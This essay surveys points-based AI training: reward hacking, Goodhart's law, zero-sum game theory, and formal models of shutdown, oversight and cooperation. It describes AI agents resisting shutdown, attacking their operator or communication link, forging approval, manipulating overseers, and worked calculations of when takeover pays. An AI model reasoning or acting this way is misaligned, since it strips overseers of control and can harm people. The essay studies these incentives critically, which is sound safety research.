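# Points-based rewards in AI training: proxy optimisation, adversarial behaviour and the zero-sum view of AI and people

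## Scores, proxies and zero-sum games

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action, its situation changes, and a rule called the reward function assigns points to what happened. At first the agent acts more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal numbers to make actions that led to high totals more likely and actions that led to low totals less likely. Let π be the agent's policy (its probability of taking each action in each situation) and r₁, r₂, …, r_T the points it earns at each step. Training searches for a policy π that makes the expected total E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] large. The designers' intentions affect the result only to the extent that the reward function captures them.

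Researchers developed much of the method on games, which already have scores. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* traces this work from a 2013 program that learned Atari video games from screen pixels to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Developers now train language models in a similar way. A model can earn points when the code it writes passes automatic tests, and a chatbot can earn them from a second model that predicts how highly people would rate its answer.

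### The reward function and the intended objective

The designers of a Go program want it to win, and they can reward it for winning. In most work, nobody can write down a formula for the goal, such as "good code" or "a helpful answer", so designers reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. The goal is called the intended objective, and the measurable stand-in is called a proxy.

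The standard illustration of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

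The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

That last detail rules out the explanation that the agent had learned badly. Given those points, circling is the better strategy, and a stronger learner would presumably settle on it too. DeepMind (2020) described the same boat as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some points along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, but it doesn't when the points are "potential-based". Roughly, the designer gives every position s a value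 Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving forward earns points and moving back loses the same number, so over a full circle the terms cancel and the agent has earned nothing (leaving aside any discount on later points). Targets that reappear after each lap lack this property, because the agent gains points every time it circles.

Clark and Amodei wrote that imperfect, easily measured proxies often work well. They suggested having agents imitate human demonstrations, having people judge the agent's attempts, and inferring a sensible reward function from many similar games. They also warned that an inferred reward function could have regions of high reward that match no goal anyone would recognise. A human judge's approval is also a proxy, though probably a better one than points for hitting targets in the lagoon.

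### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists met this problem in the 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so early in the decade they began to set targets for the quantity of money. That quantity can be measured in several ways. As the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country naturally chose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

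Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. The word "law" makes it sound better established than it is. Goodhart called his remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. He did give two reasons to think it applies generally. People change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to, and the authorities who set the target may overlook the manipulation because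 they like to be able to report success. Neither reason is enough to predict how quickly a given measure will fail, or whether it will fail badly enough to matter.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, made the idea more precise for use in computing. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this. Their definition does not require any intent to deceive. In the boat's case, it was enough that training explored ways of playing that the designers had not considered when they used score as a proxy for racing. They add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they expect it to matter more for AI than for older kinds of management by metrics.

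AI researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score in a way that fails or harms the intended objective. The circling boat is an example because its score goes up while the race goes unfinished, whereas a boat that crashes and scores nothing is just bad at the game. The term describes what a system does, regardless of why, so it covers both a system that finds a loophole by blind trial and error and one that works out what the grader checks and acts accordingly.

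### Payoffs and three kinds of game

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, "zero-sum" has an exact meaning that is much narrower than the everyday one. In the everyday sense, people might call a situation zero-sum when an AI system's score differs from what its designers want, because they see the machine's gain as people's loss.

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how much a player prefers an outcome, not the amount of money, territory or points the player receives. A parent who lets a child win at cards collects fewer points but may have a higher payoff than by winning.

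*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' payoffs move together. At one end, in games of pure common interest, also called common-payoff games, all players rank the outcomes identically. An example is two friends who have lost each other in a crowd and want to pick the same meeting place. At the other end, in games of pure conflicting interest, whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's. Two-player games of this kind are called zero-sum games. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game. For example, a buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both may prefer a sale at a middling price to no sale.

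In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself, so the players have nothing to negotiate. Someone who treats a mixed-motive game as zero-sum will miss gains that both sides could have had.

### Matching pennies

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* that zero-sum games should not be named after a sum, because they are about opposed preferences. A children's game is enough to show this.

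In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0, the payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is "constant-sum".

| Version | Choices match (Alice, Bob) | Choices differ (Alice, Bob) | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Subtract ½ from both players | ½, −½ | −½, ½ | 0 and 0 |
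| Subtract 1 from Alice only | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Multiply Alice's original payoffs by 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 1 | 10 and 1 |

All four rows describe the same game, even though the third version looks unfair to Alice, who can only lose, and the last looks generous to her. A payoff scale represents a player's preferences, including which gambles she would take over which others, and its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of Alice's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes neither her preferences nor how anyone should play. In every row, the only stable arrangement is for each player to choose heads half the time, because if either player favours one side, the other player can exploit it.

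So the fourth version is as much a zero-sum game as the second, even though the players' payoffs do not add up to zero, or even to the same total in every outcome. Adding the payoffs is meaningless without a way to compare a unit of Alice's satisfaction with a unit of Bob's, and ordinary game theory has no such method.

What survives every such rescaling is a shape. Plot each possible outcome as a point, with Alice's payoff across and Bob's payoff up. In a two-player zero-sum game all the points lie on one straight line that slopes downwards:

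u_Bob = −α · u_Alice + β, with α greater than 0.

In the last row of the table α is 0.1 and β is 1. If the line slopes upwards, the players want the same things and the game is common-payoff. If the points do not lie on a line at all, the motives are mixed. (A player who is indifferent between all outcomes gives a flat or vertical line, a case that rarely matters.)

Game theorists had long claimed that fully opposed preferences imply this straight-line relationship between payoffs, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) knew of no proof and gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves a version for two-person games with convex strategy sets and bilinear payoffs. Any finite table of payoffs meets these conditions if players can randomise their choices. The name "zero-sum" has stuck, though Demski would call such games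 "completely adversarial", meaning that no change of outcome helps one player without hurting the other.

### Zero-sum in points, zero-sum in payoffs

A game that moves a resource around without creating any is not necessarily zero-sum. People often call theft or an election zero-sum because it does this with property or power, but that is a claim about the resource.

Suppose two people must divide £100. Every pound for one is a pound less for the other, so the division is zero-sum in pounds. Suppose also that each values money at the square root of the amount, so that the first pounds matter more than the last. An even split gives each of them a payoff of √50, about 7.1. Tossing a coin for the whole sum gives each an expected payoff of half of √100, which is 5. The game is mixed-motive because both do better with the split than with the coin toss, even though the total amount of money is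 fixed.

A game can also be zero-sum when the total number of points grows. If two players care only about being ahead, each one's payoff is their own points minus the other's, and they remain perfectly opposed even if the total rises from ten to ten thousand. We can't tell what kind of game it is from the points alone, without knowing what the players want from them.

If we treat the agent's score in the boat race as its payoff, the agent would rank three outcomes in this order: circling in the lagoon, finishing the course, and drifting without hitting anything. The designers would rank finishing first. Both would prefer finishing to drifting, and that one shared preference is enough to make the game mixed-motive rather than zero-sum, even though this is a textbook case of reward hacking. It is also doubtful that the agent has a payoff and that the score is it. The training algorithm uses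 the points to adjust the agent. Whether the finished system prefers outcomes with more points is a factual question about that system, and defining the score as its payoff doesn't answer it.

Three views of points-based training start from these ideas. The first is that a system that maximises a score hard enough becomes an opponent of anyone who could limit that score. The second is that people and AI systems can gain a great deal by cooperating, and that treating them as rivals wastes those gains. The third, an engineer's view, is that win-or-lose scoring is a useful way to train capable systems and doesn't imply a contest with people outside the training. This third view is compatible with either of the others. The views differ on four questions: how far training can push a points proxy before the results get worse, whether systems trained on points come to pursue points, when a score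 rewards working against people, and which dealings between people and AI are zero-sum in payoffs rather than only in points or resources.

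## The view that a score-maximiser becomes an opponent

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that a simulated drone had turned on its operator, but no such simulation had taken place. He later told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023).

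In the story, the drone gets points in training for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator has the final say on each strike. When the operator refuses a strike, the drone misses out on points, so it kills the operator. After the trainers start deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroys the communication tower the operator uses to send refusals.

Hamilton still thought nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story isn't evidence of how real drones behave, but anyone can check its reasoning about scores on paper. It is the simplest case of a score-maximiser becoming an opponent, which happens without any hostility, because the person's decisions lower a score that the system is good at raising.

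### Repairing the drone's score

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, the operator vetoes four of them, and the drone can strike any site unless a veto arrives for it. The table shows the drone's total points under four sets of rules, of which only the second includes a penalty.

| Rule | Obey | Remove the operator | Cut the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
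| The same, minus 50 for harming the operator | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| No strike without the operator's approval | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed sites also pay 10 points | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The drone loses 40 points by obeying the four vetoes, so it scores higher with any way round them that loses fewer than 40. The 50-point penalty protects the operator but not the radio link. Designers can add a penalty for attacking the link and for other methods, but they have to think of each method first. The penalty also has to be larger when more points are at stake. If the operator vetoed six sites, obeying would earn 40 points, and killing the operator would earn 50 even after the penalty.

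The War Zone asked why the designers would dock points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright. The approval rule in the third row is a block of this kind, because the weapon fires only when the operator sends a signal. Cutting the link therefore earns the drone nothing. But the drone still gets 40 more points if the operator approves all ten sites instead of six. It could get those points by making a harmless building look like a missile site on the operator's screen, or by forging the signal. The rule also lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming its radio, so commanders would be tempted to allow exceptions.

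The fourth row applies an idea that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference. When an agent is overridden, it receives as many points as the override made it lose, so it gains nothing by preventing one. Small differences in points can upset this balance. If each strike burns fuel worth 1 point, a strike brings in 9 points and a veto brings in 10, so the drone does best by provoking vetoes. Setting the veto reward at 9 points fixes that, but if switching off the radio saves half a point of power, the drone then does better by switching it off, which blocks vetoes. Even a perfectly indifferent drone has no reason to repair a broken link or warn the operator about it.

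### Why many goals favour resisting interference

The argument barely depends on the points being for missile sites. On any task that takes time, whether destroying missiles or fetching coffee, an agent will usually score lower if someone switches it off halfway or sets it to work on something else.

Steve Omohundro made the general case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a chess-playing robot. Nobody programs it to resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines or acquire resources, but each of these would help it play and win more chess. He called such drives tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Benson-Tilsen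 and Soares later formalised Omohundro's thesis. However, Clark (2026), who reviews Omohundro's paper among other works in *The Veto Variable* before adding his own model, notes that their theorems are about acquiring resources and don't deal with shutdown directly.

The best-known theorems on power-seeking come from Turner and colleagues (2021). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. In many of these environments, shutdown closes options off. For example, an agent might have to choose between accepting shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, and carrying on, which lets it pick from three others. If the four outcomes are given random values, there is a three-in-four chance that the agent can reach the best one only by carrying on.

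"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the count doesn't give the probability that a particular one will favour resisting shutdown. The theorems also describe optimal policies, those that earn the highest possible total reward, and Turner himself has argued that trained systems may not be reward-maximisers at all. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to narrow the gap between optimal policies and trained systems. They assumed only that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with its behaviour in training, and argued that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They did not test this argument experimentally, and it still assumes that the agent has a goal.

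The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has a more basic objection. He argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but that we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that we don't need to average over random desires. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for a year, shutdown in month three lowers the chance of achieving it. This seems right, but it shows much less than the chess story suggests, since a reason to avoid shutdown can be very small. Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size.

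Instrumental convergence is about agents that value power only for what it leads to. Designers can make the problem worse by rewarding the means directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a worked example in which an agent passes through an instrumental goal to reach a terminal goal with a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an unrewarding common state before it can try again. If a proxy gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent can collect an average of M/20 by staying there, which is more than it would average by going on to the terminal goal. Similarly, a drone that earned a few points for every minute in radio silence might stay silent and never go on to the missile sites.

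### When the score leaves things out

A badly chosen score can harm people even if they never try to override it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy score that counts only J of them, where J is less than L.

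Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy includes, so the optimisation would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. The best the designers can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

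Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 5, 5 and 7, in that order. This uses the whole budget (1 + 25 + 25 + 49) and gives a utility of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Optimising it could at first take the system to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises utility to 20. But the proxy can still rise, and it peaks when revenue and quality are each √50, about 7.1, and diversity and well-being are both zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. So the robot's changes first serve the designers' goals and later conflict with them, although its objective stays the same.

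The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. Roughly, the first is that, for any level of utility we choose, a large enough change in any direction produces a world that is either impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something eventually brings utility down to any level, however low. In the example, though, the loss stops at 14.1, because the constraint uses squares and pushing well-being below zero therefore frees no attention for anything else.

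In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer restated the theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. This makes the theorem sound a little less impressive, but it shows that in a real case we should check how bad the worst outcome could be. The worst outcome is fairly tolerable when a system recommends dull content, but not when it manages a food supply. The meta-review also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

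### How much a safe score would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers would need an impractical amount of information to write a proxy that avoids these problems for a sufficiently capable agent. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment.

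They start from a comparison between two ignorant robots. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce them, and the result would probably look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between the average results of these two kinds of ignorance, and call anything below it catastrophic. Then they prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must carry about what the designers want:

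bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ ε).

Here ε is roughly the true value that people get when an agent optimises an unrelated objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, in this case those of two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The number p is the highest chance that any single outcome will turn out to be achievable. One safe outcome is no help if the agent can't bring it about, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes to provide fallbacks.

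With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small dataset. The word "impractical" depends on far more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one full history of a software system might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of them.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a blackout a minute later. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between clusters. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and training on human judgements relies on that structure. I would therefore use the bound to explain why patching one exploit at a time may never finish, not to estimate how much data designers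 need.

In their hypothetical case, a power company rewards a coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Designers could add patches forbidding both tricks once they noticed them, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

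Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that gains on a suitable proxy would be real gains, but it would need to know what the designers had left out. Or people could replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This works in their model if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people respond. People must also remain able to change the proxy, and a robot that maximises the current one has a reason to stop them, as in the example of the drone and the communication tower.

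### When a takeover would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts a price on preventing interference for good. An agent earns 1 point per time step. At each step people shut it down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. It values each later step at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. If it cooperates, its expected total is

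1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

It can also seize control at the start. It then loses C points and the first step's reward, but people can never shut it down afterwards, so its total is γ/(1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 points and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the number of points lost in the takeover. Seizing control therefore earns more whenever C is below 48.75. A patient agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a seemingly small shutdown risk.

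The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Saklakov takes the shutdown probability as fixed, so the agent can't lower it by behaving well. If good behaviour cut it to 0.1 percent, the break-even cost would fall from 48.75 to about 8, and if the probability fell to zero, the agent would lose a point by taking over even at no cost. The model also assumes that takeover always succeeds. With the original numbers, if a failed attempt led to permanent shutdown, the agent would need a better than 51 percent chance of success for even a costless attempt to be worthwhile.

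Saklakov claims that for "almost all" reward functions a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to confront people, citing Turner and colleagues, who wrote "most" and assumed symmetry conditions. His own formulas produce exceptions. For example, an agent that values each step half as much as the last and faces a 50 percent risk of shutdown per step does worse by seizing control, even when doing so carries no penalty. His conclusion that an aligned agent never attacks is close to true by definition, because he represents alignment as an enormous value of C.

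He then adds a human who can either trust the agent or shut it down first, and concludes that peace is unstable unless the agent would strictly lose by fighting. That would rule out utility indifference, which aims to make the agent's gain from fighting exactly zero. But peace with an exactly indifferent agent is still an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The agent gains nothing by attacking, and the human gains nothing by shutting down an agent that cooperates. This equilibrium is fragile for the same reason the indifferent drone was. When the agent would gain by fighting, Saklakov's conclusion that trust can't last does follow from his assumptions.

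### The price of a veto

Takeover is an extreme response to oversight, and Clark compares it with quieter ones. He treats the possibility of an override as a cost. If people override the agent with probability v, and an override costs it L on average, it expects to lose d = vL compared with a world in which nobody intervenes. It can accept that loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them. Relative to accepting the loss, a response is worth roughly

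qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance that it works, Δ is how much of the loss it then recovers, c is its cost, p is now the chance that it provokes an override that would not otherwise have happened, and d′ is the loss from that override.

Suppose the agent's goal is worth 100 when fully achieved, and there is a 10 percent chance of an override that reduces that value by 50. The expected loss is 5. A campaign of influence uses up 1, has an even chance of recovering 4, and may provoke an override that reduces the value by 60. If the chance of provoking one is 5 percent, the campaign loses 1.75 on average, so the agent does better to comply. If the chance is 1 percent, the campaign gains 0.45 on average, so better detection alone can determine whether the agent does better to comply.

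Removing people is much less attractive at these values. People supply electricity, hardware and maintenance. If the agent loses 20 without them, removing them leaves it 15 worse off overall, even if removal uses no resources and is certain to succeed. Clark points out that this protection shrinks as agents become able to supply themselves, and that it covers humanity at large but not the few people who hold the veto, since locking out the operators doesn't cut off the electricity.

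Employees and contractors face similar calculations about whoever can dismiss them, but they almost never remove that person. Instead, as Clark observes, they make themselves hard to replace, lobby, and withhold information. If the comparison holds for AI, the opponent in this view is more likely to resemble a firm managing its regulator than Hamilton's drone.

Clark argues that even a goal of maximising human welfare would not fully prevent this. Such a goal rules out wiping out the people whose welfare it counts, but manipulating a few overseers reduces total welfare only by what those overseers lose. He puts the number of people who oversee frontier AI at around 20,000 out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 per million, so their loss barely changes the total. The argument depends on adding up welfare person by person and counting manipulation as a harm only to the people manipulated. Clark accepts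 that it fails if living under an unaccountable power is itself a loss to everyone.

His calculation also assumes that the agent's goal is "settled", meaning that the agent sees no corrective value in an override. Hamilton's drone has such a goal, because a veto changes its score but gives it no information about which sites it ought to destroy. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes could gain from their interventions, which would make the loss d negative. The same can happen when an agent is unsure what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence, as in the off-switch game.

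## The view that people and AI systems can gain by cooperating

There are two separate arguments for cooperation between people and AI systems. The first is about design. If an AI shares a person's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is, it has a reason to welcome being overruled. The second is that, even if designers fail to build such a system, people and an AI with different goals might still do better by trading than by fighting.

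### Sharing the person's payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the design that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward after each step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. In game theory this is a common-payoff game, so any trouble between the players comes from what the robot doesn't know.

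The robot should learn the human's desires without adopting them. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Its objective is always to do well according to the human's reward function, and it gets better at this as it learns what that function is.

Sharing a payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. Suppose the robot starts with no information about θ and assumes that she chooses as if she were working alone. If she makes two paperclips, it learns only that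 θ is above one half. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that in AI the misalignment comes entirely from the information gap, because if we could write down the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. They assume that designers can install whatever objective they choose. If training on points doesn't reliably make a system want points, training on a shared reward may not reliably make it want that reward either.

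### What a robot gains by deferring

The same four researchers, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, leaving her free to press the off switch.

Suppose that she knows U and chooses rationally. She lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot, which doesn't know U, compares averages:

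E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better option the robot could choose on its own. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person to decide, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Even though the action is likely to be good, the robot gains 4 by letting her decide, because her decision contains information that it lacks.

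If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. Acting and waiting both yield 10, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting better. An agent that maximises fixed points, like the drone in Hamilton's story, is in this position. If it expects approval with probability p, waiting earns p times the points on average, while acting earns all of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew a human's utility function exactly could still lack a fact that she knows, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous. An off switch would be useful to that robot too, if it allowed for the possibility that she knew something it didn't.

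### Human error and mistaken beliefs

People make mistakes, so a robot designed to get good results should sometimes overrule them. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler turn it off.

Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. In the example above, waiting is now worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting as long as e is below one third. But if the robot comes to believe that the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that learns quickly will soon find that most people err too often for it to defer to them.

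Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model of error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more random. With β at 5, she would allow the +10 action 88 percent of the time and the −20 action only 2 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 7. This model of error helps the argument, but people also make large mistakes when much is at stake, especially when they can't follow what the machine is proposing.

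If the robot's beliefs are sound, it ought to overrule a person who is wrong. Ryan Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that its beliefs may not be sound. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) The off-switch result assumes that the robot's starting beliefs about U match the distribution that U really comes from. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature draws U at random and only the human sees the draw. Carey describes cases in which the programmers make an error in the set of reward functions the robot considers, and the error removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

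For example, suppose that the action is worth −20, but the programmers left out the consideration that makes it harmful, so every reward function in the robot's model values it at +10. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, so it disables the switch because, by its estimate, doing so serves her interests. An off switch matters most when the designers have made an error, but here the error leads the robot to disable it. Carey therefore argued for shutdown methods that rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify, rather than the correctness of the system's entire model of human values.

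One reply is to make the robot less certain. In the off-switch model, more variance in the robot's beliefs makes deferring more attractive, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend an "appropriate level of uncertainty". This helps against overconfidence, but it helps in the example just given only if the extra uncertainty covers the consideration that the programmers missed.

Another reply is to let the robot consider far more possible goals. A few early experiments with assistance games used around ten or fewer, in small grid worlds where the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A larger set is more likely to include a goal close to the human's real one, but this isn't guaranteed, and the robot also needs to assign sensible probabilities to the goals. Recent theory mostly sets this difficulty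 aside. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes, like the rest of the literature, that both players know the starting distribution over goals. Carey's objection still seems to me to limit the theorem, which gives systems with roughly correct beliefs a reason to defer but offers no protection against other systems.

When people disagree, a robot can share one person's payoff, or maximise a total that no single person shares, but it can't be in a common-payoff game with all of them at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. Each person then has a reason to mislead it, for instance by presenting a mild preference as a strong one, and impossibility theorems from voting theory suggest that no simple rule will remove this incentive. The paper examines a partial remedy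 in which people demonstrate their preferences by choosing things they must live with, so that exaggerating has a downside for them.

### An AI with goals of its own

The second argument applies even if the AI shares no one's payoff. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by a legal scholar and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine how people and an AI would interact if the AI met three conditions. The first is that its goals conflict with people's. The second is that it can reason strategically, which means it anticipates what others will do and plans accordingly. The third is that it has moderate power, so people can't reliably control it, but it can't be confident of overpowering them without large losses.

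They model people as one player and AIs as another. Each player can either attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
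| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. So the AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true of people. Both attack and end up with 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

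Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AI systems into conflict. An AI system is its developer's property, and the developer owns all of its time and earnings. Any effort the system spends on its own goals is therefore a loss to the developer, and a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The developer will want to delete or retrain the first system, and the courts and police would take the developer's side. An AI that foresees this has little to lose by resisting, and the threat of punishment would do almost nothing to deter it because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

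The proposal depends on the prisoner's dilemma being a mixed-motive game. Both sides prefer 3000 each to 1000 each, so a change in the law could steer them towards the better outcome. In a zero-sum game, no outcome would be better than fighting for both sides. In this model, people and AIs end up at war even though both would rather avoid it.

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. It rests on assumptions, including that attacking first gives a large advantage and that a successful attack is worth more than being left in peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a fair way to test a remedy, but it isn't evidence that current law produces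 those payoffs.

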